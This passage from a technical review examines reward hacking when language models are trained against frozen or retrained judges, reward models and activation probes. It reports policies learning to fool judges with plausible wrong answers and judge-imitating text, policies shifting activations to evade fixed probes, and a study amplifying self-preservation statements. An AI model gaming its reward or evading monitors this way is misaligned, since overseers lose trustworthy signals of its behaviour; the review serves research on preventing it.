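| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 60% → 88% | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.76 | 62% → 100% | 0.02 | 0.99 |
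| OLMo 2 7B | 0.83 | 59% → 94% | 0.21 | 0.85 |

Average accuracy never rose by more than 0.04 in any of the 12 combinations, so these runs lack the early improvement in Gao and colleagues' curves. Wang repeated the training with a reward for correct answers only. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy then gained 5.4 percentage points, so the judges had caused its earlier lack of progress. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance, so something other than the judges may have held it back.

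Within each family, the policy fooled the larger judge less. Over all 12 combinations, the rank correlation between the judge's AUC and the final fooled fraction was −0.69. Size predicted the fooled fraction poorly across families, with the three judges of 7 or 8 billion parameters having final fractions of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85. AUC did not fully predict it either, since the policy fooled the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge more than the 8-billion-parameter Llama judge, although the two started with almost equal AUCs.

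The small policy reached a fooled fraction of 0.5 against the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge after about 26 steps, while the larger policy took about 90 steps against the 7-billion-parameter one. The gap between judge and policy was wider in the first pair, so if the gap determined how long this took, the small policy should have needed at least as many steps as the larger one. The result favours the judge's own ability as the explanation, but Wang had only two to four runs per combination and could not separate the two explanations statistically.

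The successful wrong answers contained ordinary mistakes rather than strange text. Of 220 that Wang examined, 127 set up the problem incorrectly and 54 contained an arithmetic slip. In one that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted, every step was right except the last, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31. Before training, this judge accepted 16% of the small policy's wrong answers, at a threshold that let through 80% of the correct ones. By the end, the unchanged judge accepted 47% of the wrong answers, because the policy had shifted towards the kinds of mistake that the judge missed.

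All of Wang's judges answered at once, without working through the problem first.

### Judges that reason before scoring

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared judges that score immediately with judges that first write out their reasoning. The tasks were general instructions with no answer key. The gold judge was a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, which graded responses from 0 to 9. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce its grades, then froze these judges and used them to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps.

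Every policy trained with an immediate judge eventually scored well with that judge and badly with gpt-oss-120b. Larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but even the largest did not prevent it, and neither did a KL penalty. The judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b before policy training, on a scale where 100 is perfect, did not predict the outcome:

| Judge | Agreement | gpt-oss-120b's scores late in training |
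|---|---|---|
| 14B, immediate | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, immediate, with grading criteria for each prompt | 89.7 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning, without examples of gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 85.1 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 85.9 | Rose |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 89.3 | Rose |

Longer reasoning by the judge also reduced reward hacking. The 8-billion-parameter judge in the table wrote 982 tokens on average. A version that wrote 43 led to worse reward hacking, and one that wrote 200 fell in between.

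The policy's responses weaken these results as evidence for reasoning judges. The gold scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply. Liu and colleagues inspected over 100 outputs from the policy based on Llama 3.1 8B and found that it had stopped doing the task and instead wrote text that misled gpt-oss-120b into giving high marks. Rewording the judge's instructions did not fix this. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the same policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark.

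The gold judge was therefore a fixed scorer with exploitable errors. The smaller judges may have learned those errors along with its reasoning, which would explain why the gold scores rose only when the judges had trained on that reasoning. The experiment shows that reasoning judges give a policy a different target, but it can't show that they track real quality for longer. They also take a lot of compute. Liu and colleagues needed as many GPUs to run the judge as to train the policy.

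### Debate in front of a frozen judge

A frozen judge can catch more errors if another model points them out. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics problems. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solves about two-thirds of the problems itself. The policy's accuracy started slightly below the judge's and soon passed it.

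Each debate has three steps:

1. The policy, in the role of Alice, writes a solution.
2. The same policy, in the role of Bob, reads it and writes a critique of at most 50 to 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the rest.

Training updates the policy in both roles, while the judge never changes. Correct answers served only to measure the results.

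Without Bob, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The judge's verdicts matched the truth less and less. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of Alice's solutions contained comments that imitated the judge or a critic. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With Bob, the judge's accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer. The peak was also slightly higher, 74.7% instead of 72.6%. Training on an answer checker reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked.

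They then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The policy fooled this judge faster, with or without Bob. Letting Alice reply to Bob's critique restored accuracy to nearly the level of debate with the normal judge. However, with the weakened judge, Bob often invented quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge was easily swayed.

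Debate gives the policy a second way to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, whether or not Alice was right. Kenton and colleagues expect this to happen unless designers restrict the players. The word limit prevents it but also stops Bob from explaining subtle errors. A frozen critic did no better than no critic, so in this set-up it helped to freeze the judge but not the critic.

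The method is slower than training with a judge alone, because Kenton and colleagues used a quarter of the learning rate to keep the two roles stable and only half of each batch to train Alice's solutions. Debate may also suit mathematics better than matters of taste, because an error in a derivation is easier to point out. Kenton and colleagues discuss a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues in which debate also raised accuracy, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

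### Reference answers and evidence

Critiques help a judge only to the extent that it can tell good critiques from bad ones. A reference answer changes the task from assessing a solution to comparing two results. In the experiments by Wang and by Kenton and colleagues, the policies did best when the reward came from a program that made this comparison.

A language model judge can still err when comparing a response with a correct answer or grading criteria, so this information helps only if the judge's verdict reliably depends on it. Ackermann and colleagues' judge had the correct answer, but the larger policy's accuracy still collapsed without a KL penalty. Liu and colleagues' grading criteria raised the judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b but did not stop the policy from exploiting the judge.

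Programs also make mistakes, and training can make those mistakes more frequent. Wang's answer checker reads the number after a fixed marker or, if there is no marker, the last number in the text. As some policies stopped using the marker, the checker began to misread answers that ended with another number, such as a correct total followed by "in 2 hours". Of 300 sampled answers that the judge had accepted and the checker had marked wrong, 17 were correct. For the larger policy with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, 12 of 50 were correct, and fixing the errors lowered the fooled fraction from 0.41 to 0.37.

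## Reward models retrained while the policy learns

Retraining a reward model can correct errors that the policy has begun to exploit, which freezing cannot do. But a reward model trained only to agree with the policy can become less accurate, as in the two-number example at the start. Whether retraining helps depends on where the new labels come from and which responses they cover.

### Joint updates with a rule-based checker

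Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, compared a frozen reward model with one that trains alongside the policy. Their 1.5-billion-parameter reward model reads a mathematics problem, the reference answer and a solution, and predicts whether the solution is correct. Before policy training, it correctly judged 89.4% of the labelled solutions in VerifyBench.

With this reward model frozen, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy collapsed around step 120. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, dropped from 58% to below 52%, while its average reward jumped to nearly 1.0, even though the reward model had the correct answer in its input. When the two were trained together, the reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy ended at 58.05%.

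Each step of the joint method, also called Cooper, works as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 solutions to each problem.
2. The reward model scores each solution against the reference answer.
3. The policy trains towards the solutions that scored above the average for their problem, with a small KL penalty.
4. Math-Verify, a rule-based checker, compares the final answers with the reference answer. The program picks one of the accepted solutions at random.
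5. An assistant model, a copy of the model the policy started from, rewrites that solution so that it reaches a wrong answer. The program repeats this until Math-Verify rejects the result.
6. The reward model trains to widen the gap between the two scores. Its loss is −log σ(R(correct) − R(wrong)), where σ is the logistic function. If there is no valid pair, the program skips the problem.

The checker and the reference answers, which supply the labels, still stay fixed throughout the loop. Math-Verify is well suited to picking correct examples. On VerifyBench, 96% of the solutions it accepted were correct, although it accepted only 63% of the correct ones because it often fails to parse unusual formats. It is less reliable for picking wrong examples, since 28% of the solutions it rejected were correct. The rewriting step partly makes up for this by deliberately introducing an error.

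The table gives average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks, calculated from the individual scores. For the Qwen policy, Hong and colleagues report higher averages than those in the table, 54.9% before training and 38.9% with the frozen reward model, but these do not match their own benchmark scores.

| Reward | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.6% | 38.5% |
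| Frozen reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Math-Verify alone | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Cooper | 58.0% | 42.7% |

Joint training clearly beats the frozen reward model, but it beats the Math-Verify checker alone by only about half a point. Unlike the frozen-model baseline, Cooper both updates the reward model and uses the checker's verdicts in training, so comparing the two doesn't show that updates would help without the checker.

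The updates did not reduce the reward model's accuracy on VerifyBench, which stayed near 89.7% throughout joint training. But VerifyBench is a fixed set of solutions, so this result is little evidence of accuracy on the policy's newest ones. Hong and colleagues list the need for a checker, the extra computation, and the reliance on an assistant model as limitations.

### Four rounds of new preference labels

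Most chatbot tasks have no answer checker. Developers can instead collect new preference labels on the policy's latest responses and retrain the reward model in rounds, a method called iterated RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, 2025) ran four rounds, using a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters to simulate the labeller. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the proxy reward models had 70 million.

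In each round, the current policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labeled the better one. A new reward model learned from these labels and then stayed frozen while the policy trained against it for 6,000 steps. The schedule resembles hard updates of a target network, except that each update adds new outside information from the gold model's labels.

After the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point exceeded about 200 nats. In the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at high KL, provided each round restarted the policy from the original model. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

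Wolf and colleagues compared three ways of using the accumulated labels and found that pooling the labels from all rounds worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Training on a fixed-size sample from all rounds was slightly better than using only the latest labels, but neither matched pooling. By the fourth round, the pooled set was four times as large as the others, so much of its advantage may come from size. Averaging the scores or the weights of successive reward models did not clearly beat using the latest one. With 160-million-parameter reward models, taking the average or the minimum of their scores came close to pooling by the fourth round.

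The policy's starting point in each round also mattered. Restarting from the original model was the most robust, although it discards what the policy has learned. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in round two and did not recover, with average gold scores at or below zero in rounds three and four. Starting from a blend of old and new weights gave steady improvement, but the worst runs still did not recover. A better reward model does not necessarily repair a policy that an earlier one has damaged, partly because a policy that has lost variety produces few alternatives to reward.

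#### Measuring the distance between two reward models

Average scores can hide disagreement about the highest-scoring responses, which have the most influence on training. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the whole distributions of proxy and gold scores. They first rescaled each set of scores to have mean 0 and variance 1, because shifting or stretching a reward does not change which policy is best. They then calculated the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

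MMD² = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(g, g′)] − 2E[k(p, g)].

Here p and p′ are two different proxy scores drawn at random, g and g′ are two gold scores, and k is a similarity that equals 1 for identical scores and falls towards 0 as the difference between them grows. They used the squared exponential kernel, k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²/(2ℓ²)), where ℓ sets the width.

Suppose half of the proxy scores are 1 and half are −1, while 90% of the gold scores are 1/3 and 10% are −3. Both sets have mean 0 and variance 1. With ℓ = 1, the three averages are 0.568, 0.821 and 0.552, so MMD² is 0.568 + 0.821 − 1.104, or about 0.28. It would be 0 if the two distributions were the same.

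In the experiments, the MMD fell at first and then rose again at high KL in every round, fastest in the first. The average scores did not show this pattern. But the MMD does not depend on which response received which score, so it would still be zero if the proxy gave the same set of scores to the wrong responses. A reward model with a low MMD may therefore still rank responses incorrectly. Training on only the latest labels gave a consistently low MMD in the final round, but training on pooled labels gave better policies.

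In theory, the rounds of retraining could settle at a reward model that no longer changes when developers retrain it on the outputs of a policy optimised against it. One proof of convergence requires, among other things, that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's outputs. Wolf and colleagues note that reinforcement learning generally does not meet this condition.

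### The term that ordinary retraining leaves out

When the reward model trains on the policy's responses, each policy update also affects the next reward model. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan derive the part of the gradient that represents this influence.

Let θ be the policy's weights and φ the reward model's. J(θ, φ) is the policy's average reward minus its KL penalty, and L(θ, φ) is the reward model's loss on labelled responses from the policy. If the reward model trains to convergence after each policy update, its weights become a function of the policy's, φ*(θ). The policy's full objective is then F(θ) = J(θ, φ*(θ)), and the chain rule gives

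∇F = ∇_θ J + (dφ*/dθ)ᵀ ∇_φ J.

Ordinary training computes only the first term, which amounts to detaching the reward model's weights. The second is the parameter-steering term. To find dφ*/dθ, note that the gradient of L with respect to φ is zero at φ*(θ) for every θ. Differentiating that condition with respect to θ gives

∇²_φθ L + (∇²_φφ L)(dφ*/dθ) = 0, so dφ*/dθ = −(∇²_φφ L)⁻¹ ∇²_φθ L.

The matrix ∇²_φφ L is the Hessian, which describes how the loss curves. The derivation assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction, so there is a single best φ.

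A simple example shows what the missing term does. Suppose the policy outputs a number y whose true quality is 4y − y², which peaks at 4 when y = 2. The reward model scores the output as wy, where w is its only weight. After each policy update, it retrains on the true quality of the current output, which it can fit exactly with w = 4 − y.

The ordinary gradient treats w as a constant, so it equals w, which is 4 − y. This is positive until y reaches 4, so a policy starting from y = 1 moves past the best output and stops at 4, where quality is 0. The steering term is the rate at which w changes with y, which is −1, times the rate at which the score changes with w, which is y. Adding this product, −y, to the ordinary gradient gives 4 − 2y, which is zero at y = 2.

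| Reward model | Output ends at | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen after fitting y = 1 | No limit | Falls without limit |
| Retrained on the current output | 4 | 0 |
| Retrained, steering term added | 2 | 4 |
| Two weights (wy + vy²), all old labels kept | 2 | 4 |

Every label in the example is correct, and each retrained model gives the current output exactly the right score. The policy still goes wrong because the label for one output doesn't determine whether slightly larger outputs are better or worse. The last row works without a steering term because the two-weight model recovers the true quality function once it has labels for two different outputs, and the ordinary gradient then leads to the right answer.

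For a language model, the steering term adds a bonus to a response's reward if training the reward model on that response would raise the scores of the policy's outputs, and a penalty if it would lower them. An overrated response usually gets a penalty because training on its label will lower those scores. However, the full objective is still predicted reward. This equals true quality in the example because the reward model fits each output exactly, but with other reward models a policy could also gain by steering them towards overrating its responses.

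#### Alignment collapse and the proposed remedy

Gauthier and colleagues call the failure of policies trained without the steering term "alignment collapse." The policy exploits a region where the reward model is inaccurate, and retraining the reward model on the resulting responses can reinforce the error. Even when retraining corrects the error, the policy may already have moved to another such region.

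Their remedy, foresighted policy optimisation, adds an estimate of the steering term to the reward. The exact term requires inverting the Hessian, which is too expensive for a large model. A simpler version uses

−(r − U) × ‖∇_φ r‖²,

where r is the predicted reward, U is the true quality, and the last factor measures how strongly the score depends on the reward model's weights. This penalises overrated responses and favours underrated ones, but it needs the true quality of every candidate. A third version, called lookahead, estimates the error from the change in the reward model's predictions between its last two updates. A response whose predicted reward has just fallen was probably overrated.

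In a test with a small neural network as the reward model, ordinary retraining first moved the policy towards the best output and then away from it. The version with access to true quality reached the best output. Ordinary retraining also came close when the network was larger or when it kept training on all past labels. Training on the last 500 samples instead of only the latest one did not reliably help. As in the one-number example, enough capacity and old data can largely remove the need for a steering term.

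The language-model test used a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 policy. For each of 500 prompts, the policy wrote eight short responses and trained on the one with the highest score. A frozen copy of the same model supplied the labels throughout, and only the last layer of the reward model was trainable. A larger model compared the trained policies on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. With ties excluded, the version with access to the labeller beat ordinary retraining on 63.2% of questions, and lookahead beat it on 54.6%.

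The first result partly reflects extra information, since that version consulted the labeller about all eight candidates before choosing one. Lookahead is the fairer test. It won 242 comparisons, lost 201 and tied 374, with a single random seed. The labels also depended on the probability the frozen model assigned to a response, not on whether the response was true, so TruthfulQA measured something other than the training goal.

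The theory's main assumption failed in the small-network test. At all 81 checkpoints that Gauthier and colleagues examined, the loss curved downwards in at least one direction. The simpler correction still pointed in almost the same direction as one calculated with the inverse Hessian (average cosine similarity 0.956).

### When a model judges its own answers

Self-judging loops have no outside labeller. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model write four answers to each GSM8K problem and judge them without a reference answer. Zhou then trained the model to prefer an answer it had accepted over one it had rejected. Because the same model is both policy and judge, each update changes both.

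Over three runs, the judge's average approval rate on the 1,319 test problems rose from 71.6% to 93.8%. Exact-match accuracy, which compares the final answer with the answer key, went from 20.9% to 20.2%. Zhou kept accuracy low on purpose by suppressing the model's reasoning, which left plenty of wrong answers for the judge to accept. The gap between approval and accuracy is

(1 − accuracy) × (share of wrong answers accepted) − accuracy × (share of correct answers rejected),

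so it can never exceed 1 − accuracy. When the policy reasoned step by step and started at 83.6%, the gap was only 8.6 points.

As with Wang's frozen judges, this failure can happen even when the judge's weights stay fixed. On a sample of 128 problems, a frozen copy of the original judge accepted 65% of the policy's wrong answers before self-play and 89% afterwards, although the number of wrong answers barely changed. Frozen judges from other model families also accepted more wrong answers after self-play. When Zhou instead trained the policy against three judges that all had to approve an answer, the share of wrong answers that passed rose from 41% to 73%. A larger judge outside the training loop also accepted 85% of wrong answers instead of 56%.

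Two rewards prevented the inflation. The first, exact match with the answer key, left the judge's gap almost unchanged and raised accuracy by about three points. For the second, the judge solved the problem without seeing the policy's answer and accepted that answer only if it matched the judge's own. Across three runs with this reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, and accuracy stayed roughly flat.

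The blind judge works because its answer does not depend on the one it is checking. It accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake, so its acceptance rate for wrong answers cannot exceed its own error rate on those problems. This judge solved 93% of the problems, while the policy solved 20%, so it served as a nearly complete answer key. A weak judge cannot serve as one. In a related test that selected among 16 candidate programs without any training, having the judge solve the problem first reduced the gap from 0.378 to 0.227 for an 8-billion-parameter judge but raised it from 0.588 to 0.637 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge.

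Self-play also doesn't always inflate approval. When a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model was both policy and judge, approval rose sharply in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two. A separate Qwen3 model that solved the problems blind prevented the inflation in all three runs where Zhou tried it.

### A reward model that reads the policy's activations

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, update a reward model on its own rankings and report gains, which seems to suggest that independent labels are not needed. Their method, R2M, gives the reward model both the response text and the policy's last-layer activations, and a small attention module combines the two. The weight on the activations starts small and grows during training.

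After each policy update, the program takes the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt and treats them as a labelled pair. The reward model is trained to widen the gap between their scores, and a second loss term sharpens the score differences within the whole group. This training changes only the attention module and the scoring layer, while the underlying large language model, which had already been trained on preference data, stays frozen.

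On the dialogue benchmark AlpacaEval 2, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy reached a length-controlled win rate of 34.5% with R2M, compared with 28.4% with a frozen reward model. On a summarisation task with a smaller policy, the win rate rose from 75.3% to 81.6%. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons also rose, from 72.3% to 77.4% in one set-up and to 78.6% in another.

The activations helped only after the new parts had trained. Without that training, the Llama 3 policy's win rate was 24.4%, about the same as when random noise replaced the activations. Updating only the scoring layer on the reward model's own rankings raised the dialogue win rate to 31.0% but lowered the summarisation win rate to 66.9%.

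These results show that self-generated labels can help for a while, at least when the reward model starts out accurate and most of it is frozen. Choosing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses in each group probably helps, because the reward model is more likely to rank them correctly than two responses with similar scores. But if the policy produces a response that the reward model greatly overrates, that response becomes the preferred example in the next update. Nothing in the loop can correct the mistake, and the sharpening term makes the reward model more confident in it.

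### When correct labels are not enough

Outside labels solve this problem only if they include the necessary comparisons. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built a case where the labels lack them. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model so that, when a prompt contained "can you", it was about equally likely to write a good response that mentioned "AI" or a poor one that didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked the model's responses for helpfulness and harmlessness.

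When two responses had similar content, the labeller chose the one without the keyword "AI" 79.4% of the time. But in 41.2% of the pairs the policy produced, the preferred response mentioned "AI" and the rejected one didn't, while the reverse was true in only 0.12%. With human labellers, the figures were 36.1% and 1.3%. A reward model trained on GPT-4.1's labels gave the response with the keyword a higher score in 76.9% of otherwise similar pairs. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of responses containing "AI" from 19.4% to 100%.

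The same method amplified brand promotion, political propaganda and statements in favour of self-preservation when the program picked the best of up to 16 responses. Four independently trained reward models preferred text without the keyword when the content was similar, but picking the response they scored highest still made the keyword more common, because the policy's good responses contained it. When Hahm and colleagues made responses with and without the keyword about equally good, the keyword did not spread.

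They also tried five rounds of relabelling and retraining. They pooled all the labels and restarted the policy from its initial model each time, the combination that worked best for Wolf and colleagues. The keyword spread about as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first. It spread more slowly in the fourth and much more slowly in the fifth, but the quality of the responses also improved more slowly.

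The new labels had little effect at first because the policy used the keyword in almost every response. Both responses in a typical new pair contained it, so the label gave no information about whether the keyword was desirable. Repeated rounds of labelling gradually diluted the original imbalance. A more direct remedy would be to add good responses without the keyword, written by people or another model, and have the labeller compare them with the policy's own.

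Hahm and colleagues deliberately created the link between quality and keyword, and they leave open whether ordinary training produces such links. It might not take many examples, though, since they found a comparable effect when such pairs made up 5% of an otherwise ordinary preference dataset.

Retraining is therefore better than freezing when the labels come from an independent source and cover both the policy's new outputs and realistic alternatives to them. Cooper's checker meets the first condition, and Cooper partly meets the second by pairing the policy's latest correct solutions with altered versions that reach a wrong answer. If new labels come only from the policy or the reward model, retraining can turn a temporary error into a training target, so freezing the reward model is usually safer.

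## Probes on a model's activations used as a training signal

A frozen reward model processes each response with its own frozen layers. A probe is often just a direction and a threshold, and it scores activations that another network computes. If that network is the policy, training can change those activations without changing the text of the response. A probe with frozen weights may then be scoring activations quite unlike the ones it was trained on.

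### Two ways to lower a probe's score

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, split the gradient of a probe penalty into two terms. Suppose the policy writes a text τ with probability π(τ), the probe gives that text a score z, and the penalty is ρ(z), which rises with the amount of the unwanted concept. Leaving out their sum over tokens, the gradient of the average penalty is

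∇E[ρ(z)] = E[ρ(z) ∇log π(τ)] + E[ρ′(z) ∇z].

The log π term makes the policy less likely to write heavily penalised texts. The ∇z term changes the score of a given text by changing the activations the policy computes for it. Detaching the score removes only the ∇z term.

A small example shows how the ∇z term can eliminate the penalty while the policy's behavior changes little. Suppose a policy writes harmful text 90% of the time. The probe scores harmful text at 2 + b and safe text at −2 + b, where b starts at 0 and is a shift that training can apply to all activations. The penalty is max(0, 1 + z), which is 3 for harmful text and 0 for safe text. The log π term pushes down the log-odds of harmful text with a strength of 0.9 × 0.1 × 3 = 0.27, and the ∇z term pushes down b with a strength of 0.9. If training takes small steps along both terms, the penalty reaches zero when b reaches −3, and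 the policy still writes harmful text 84% of the time.

### Four designs

A designer can respond to this in several ways, which differ in what is frozen and where gradients may flow. The last column of the table shows the result of each in the example.

| Design | Probe's weights | Network that computes the activations | Gradient through the score | Share of harmful text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probe with gradients | Fixed | Current policy | Yes | Stops at 84% |
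| Refitted probe with gradients | Updated during training | Current policy | Yes | Falls towards 0 |
| Detached score | Fixed or updated | Current policy | No | Falls towards 0 |
| Frozen copy | Usually fixed | Saved copy of a model | No | Falls towards 0 |

Refitting works in the example because the probe's threshold moves along with b. Harmful text keeps its score of 2, so the only lasting way to lower the penalty is to write less of it. Detaching works because it stops the penalty's gradient from changing b directly. But in a real network, the same weights affect both the text and the activations, so updates that change the text can also change b.

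In the frozen-copy design, the policy writes a response, the frozen copy processes it, and the probe scores the copy's activations. Reinforcement learning then uses the score as a reward. The policy can affect these activations only through the text it writes. The design is therefore much like an ordinary frozen reward model with a very small trained part, and the policy can exploit errors in the score in the same way.

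### Rewarding corrections with a frozen copy

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used a frozen copy to reduce hallucinations, meaning false claims that a model states as fact. They work at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and call the method RLFR (reinforcement learning from feature rewards). The policy was Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 12-billion-parameter model from Google. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, labelled claims in its long factual answers, and the researchers trained four probes on these labels:

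1. One probe finds the claims in an answer.
2. Another estimates whether each claim is a hallucination. If it exceeds a threshold, the program asks the policy, in a separate context, to maintain, retract or correct the claim.
3. The last two probes grade the policy's reply, one for retractions and the other for corrections.

During training, the grading probes read the activations of the frozen starting model. The reward was the probes' score multiplied by the frozen model's written judgements of whether the reply was legible and on topic. Training ran for 360 steps.

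The headline result is 58% fewer hallucinations on held-out questions, but this is with the probing system running while the model answers. The system inserts each correction into the answer, and the model continues from there. It also chooses the best of 32 candidate corrections. The comparisons make it possible to separate the effect of training:

| Set-up | Reduction in hallucinations |
|---|---|
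| Untrained model, with probes and inserted corrections | 31% |
| Trained model, with the probes off | 10% |
| Trained model, with probes and inserted corrections | 57% |
| The same, choosing the best of 32 corrections | 58% |

With the probes off, training accounts for a 10% reduction. When the trained and untrained models both use the probes and inserted corrections, training adds about 26 percentage points to the untrained model's reduction. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a web article about the study, explains that inserting corrections makes the rest of an answer more accurate because later claims no longer build on the error. That effect alone gave a 24.9% reduction without RLFR training.

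With no corrections inserted, the trained model made an average of 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so its 10% improvement did not come from saying less. Gemini preferred its answers 50.9% of the time, so their overall quality was about the same. Computing the probe rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, whereas Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000.

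RLFR's main experiments can't show how much the frozen copy contributed, because they include no run in which the grading probes read the changing policy. Goodfire argues that the frozen copy made the policy learn to write better text instead of learning to produce activations that fool the probes. The paper is more cautious and says that further optimisation might change the result. In addition, Gemini supplied both the probes' training labels and the final grades, so the policy could have gained from errors that the probes learned from Gemini, although the researchers also checked samples by hand.

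### Fixed and refitted probes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (Libon et al., 2026) directly compares fixed and refitted probes. The experiments started with two models that readily complied with harmful requests: Mistral 7B Instruct, which has no built-in moderation, and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct with its refusal behaviour removed. The researchers trained the probes on 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers from an existing labelled dataset.

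At each of 50 training steps, the policy answered eight harmful and eight benign prompts. The loss used the penalty from the example above to push the probe's score for every answer token below −1. A KL term kept the policy close to the original model on ordinary instructions. In the refitted runs, the probe then trained further on the updated policy's activations for the original labelled answers.

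In Libon and colleagues' formulation, this loss acts on finished text and contains only the ∇z term. It does not directly make harmful text less likely, but it can still change what the policy writes, because later layers use the same activations to choose the next word.

With fixed probes, the loss fell to zero, but harmfulness stayed above 0.40 for both models and every type of probe. Harmfulness here is the StrongREJECT score, which rates from 0 to 1 how useful an answer is to someone with a harmful aim. The activations for harmful and harmless answers had shifted in the same direction, so the harmful ones ended up on the safe side of the fixed threshold. The two groups were still easy to tell apart, and the policy's behaviour had changed far less than one would expect from the loss.

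Refitting the probe lowered scores much more than keeping it fixed. On 40 held-out harmful requests, Mistral's score fell from 0.73 to 0.61 with a fixed linear probe and to 0.06 with a refitted one. Llama's fell from 0.76 to 0.53 and 0.22, respectively. A refitted set of 16 probes, all of which the activations had to satisfy, lowered the scores further, to 0.01 for Mistral and 0.05 for Llama. Training a new probe from scratch after every update worked about as well overall as continuing to train the old one, which suggests that the benefit comes from fitting the probe to the policy's current activations.

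The same method improved honesty in Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model. The test, MASK, measures whether a model under pressure contradicts the answer it gives when asked plainly. When a user demanded an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the original model cited whistleblowers and suppressed records that it had made up, while the trained model objected that the premise was false. The overall honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one refitted linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of them. Scores on general benchmarks stayed close to the original model's. The test had only 100 prompts, so each score has a standard error of about 0.05. The 0.75 is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the checkpoints by their scores on this same test. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain the rise from 0.47.

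The labels used for refitting are independent, but they cover old answers rather than the policy's new ones, and they don't show what a good reply to a harmful request looks like. This may be why the policy's answers were often strange. At most 1% of responses to harmful requests were explicit refusals. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the Llama model explained that a "bomb" is an especially tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Many other answers, especially from Mistral, were broken or repetitive text. In the honesty experiment, the answers stayed coherent.

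The improvement was also easy to undo. After ordinary fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations, harmfulness in one of the probe-trained Llama models rose from 0.09 to 0.83. In the standard Llama 3 8B Instruct, trained to refuse in the usual way, harmfulness stayed at about 0.12. Libon and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that further training easily overrides the small weight update the probes produced.

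### Using a probe's score as a reward

Fel and colleagues, also at Goodfire, repeated the harmfulness experiment with the same models, training data and KL term. They replaced the loss with a reward, so only the log π term acted on harmfulness. Each token received a lower reward the more harm the text after it contained, and nearby text counted most.

They also used a simpler probe, based on a difference of means. Its direction runs from the average activation for safe answers to the average for harmful ones, and its score is how far a new activation lies along that direction. In one version, the probe used the current policy's activations, and they recomputed the direction after every update and blocked gradients through the score. In the other, the probe used activations from a frozen copy of the starting model.

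On the prompts used to choose checkpoints, the frozen-copy reward lowered harmfulness from 0.70 to 0.01 for Mistral and from 0.71 to 0.01 for Llama. Refitted probes with gradients lowered it to 0.16 for Mistral and 0.19 for Llama. The next table covers prompts that were not used to choose checkpoints. "Safe" is how often the model answered harmless requests that look like harmful ones.

| Training signal | Mistral: harmfulness | Mistral: safe | Llama: harmfulness | Llama: safe |
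|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 91% | 0.72 | 89% |
| Preference pairs chosen by a text judge | 0.38 | 91% | 0.52 | 90% |
| Refitted probe with gradients | 0.21 | 91% | 0.30 | 86% |
| Difference of means, current policy, detached | 0.01 | 72% | 0.02 | 73% |
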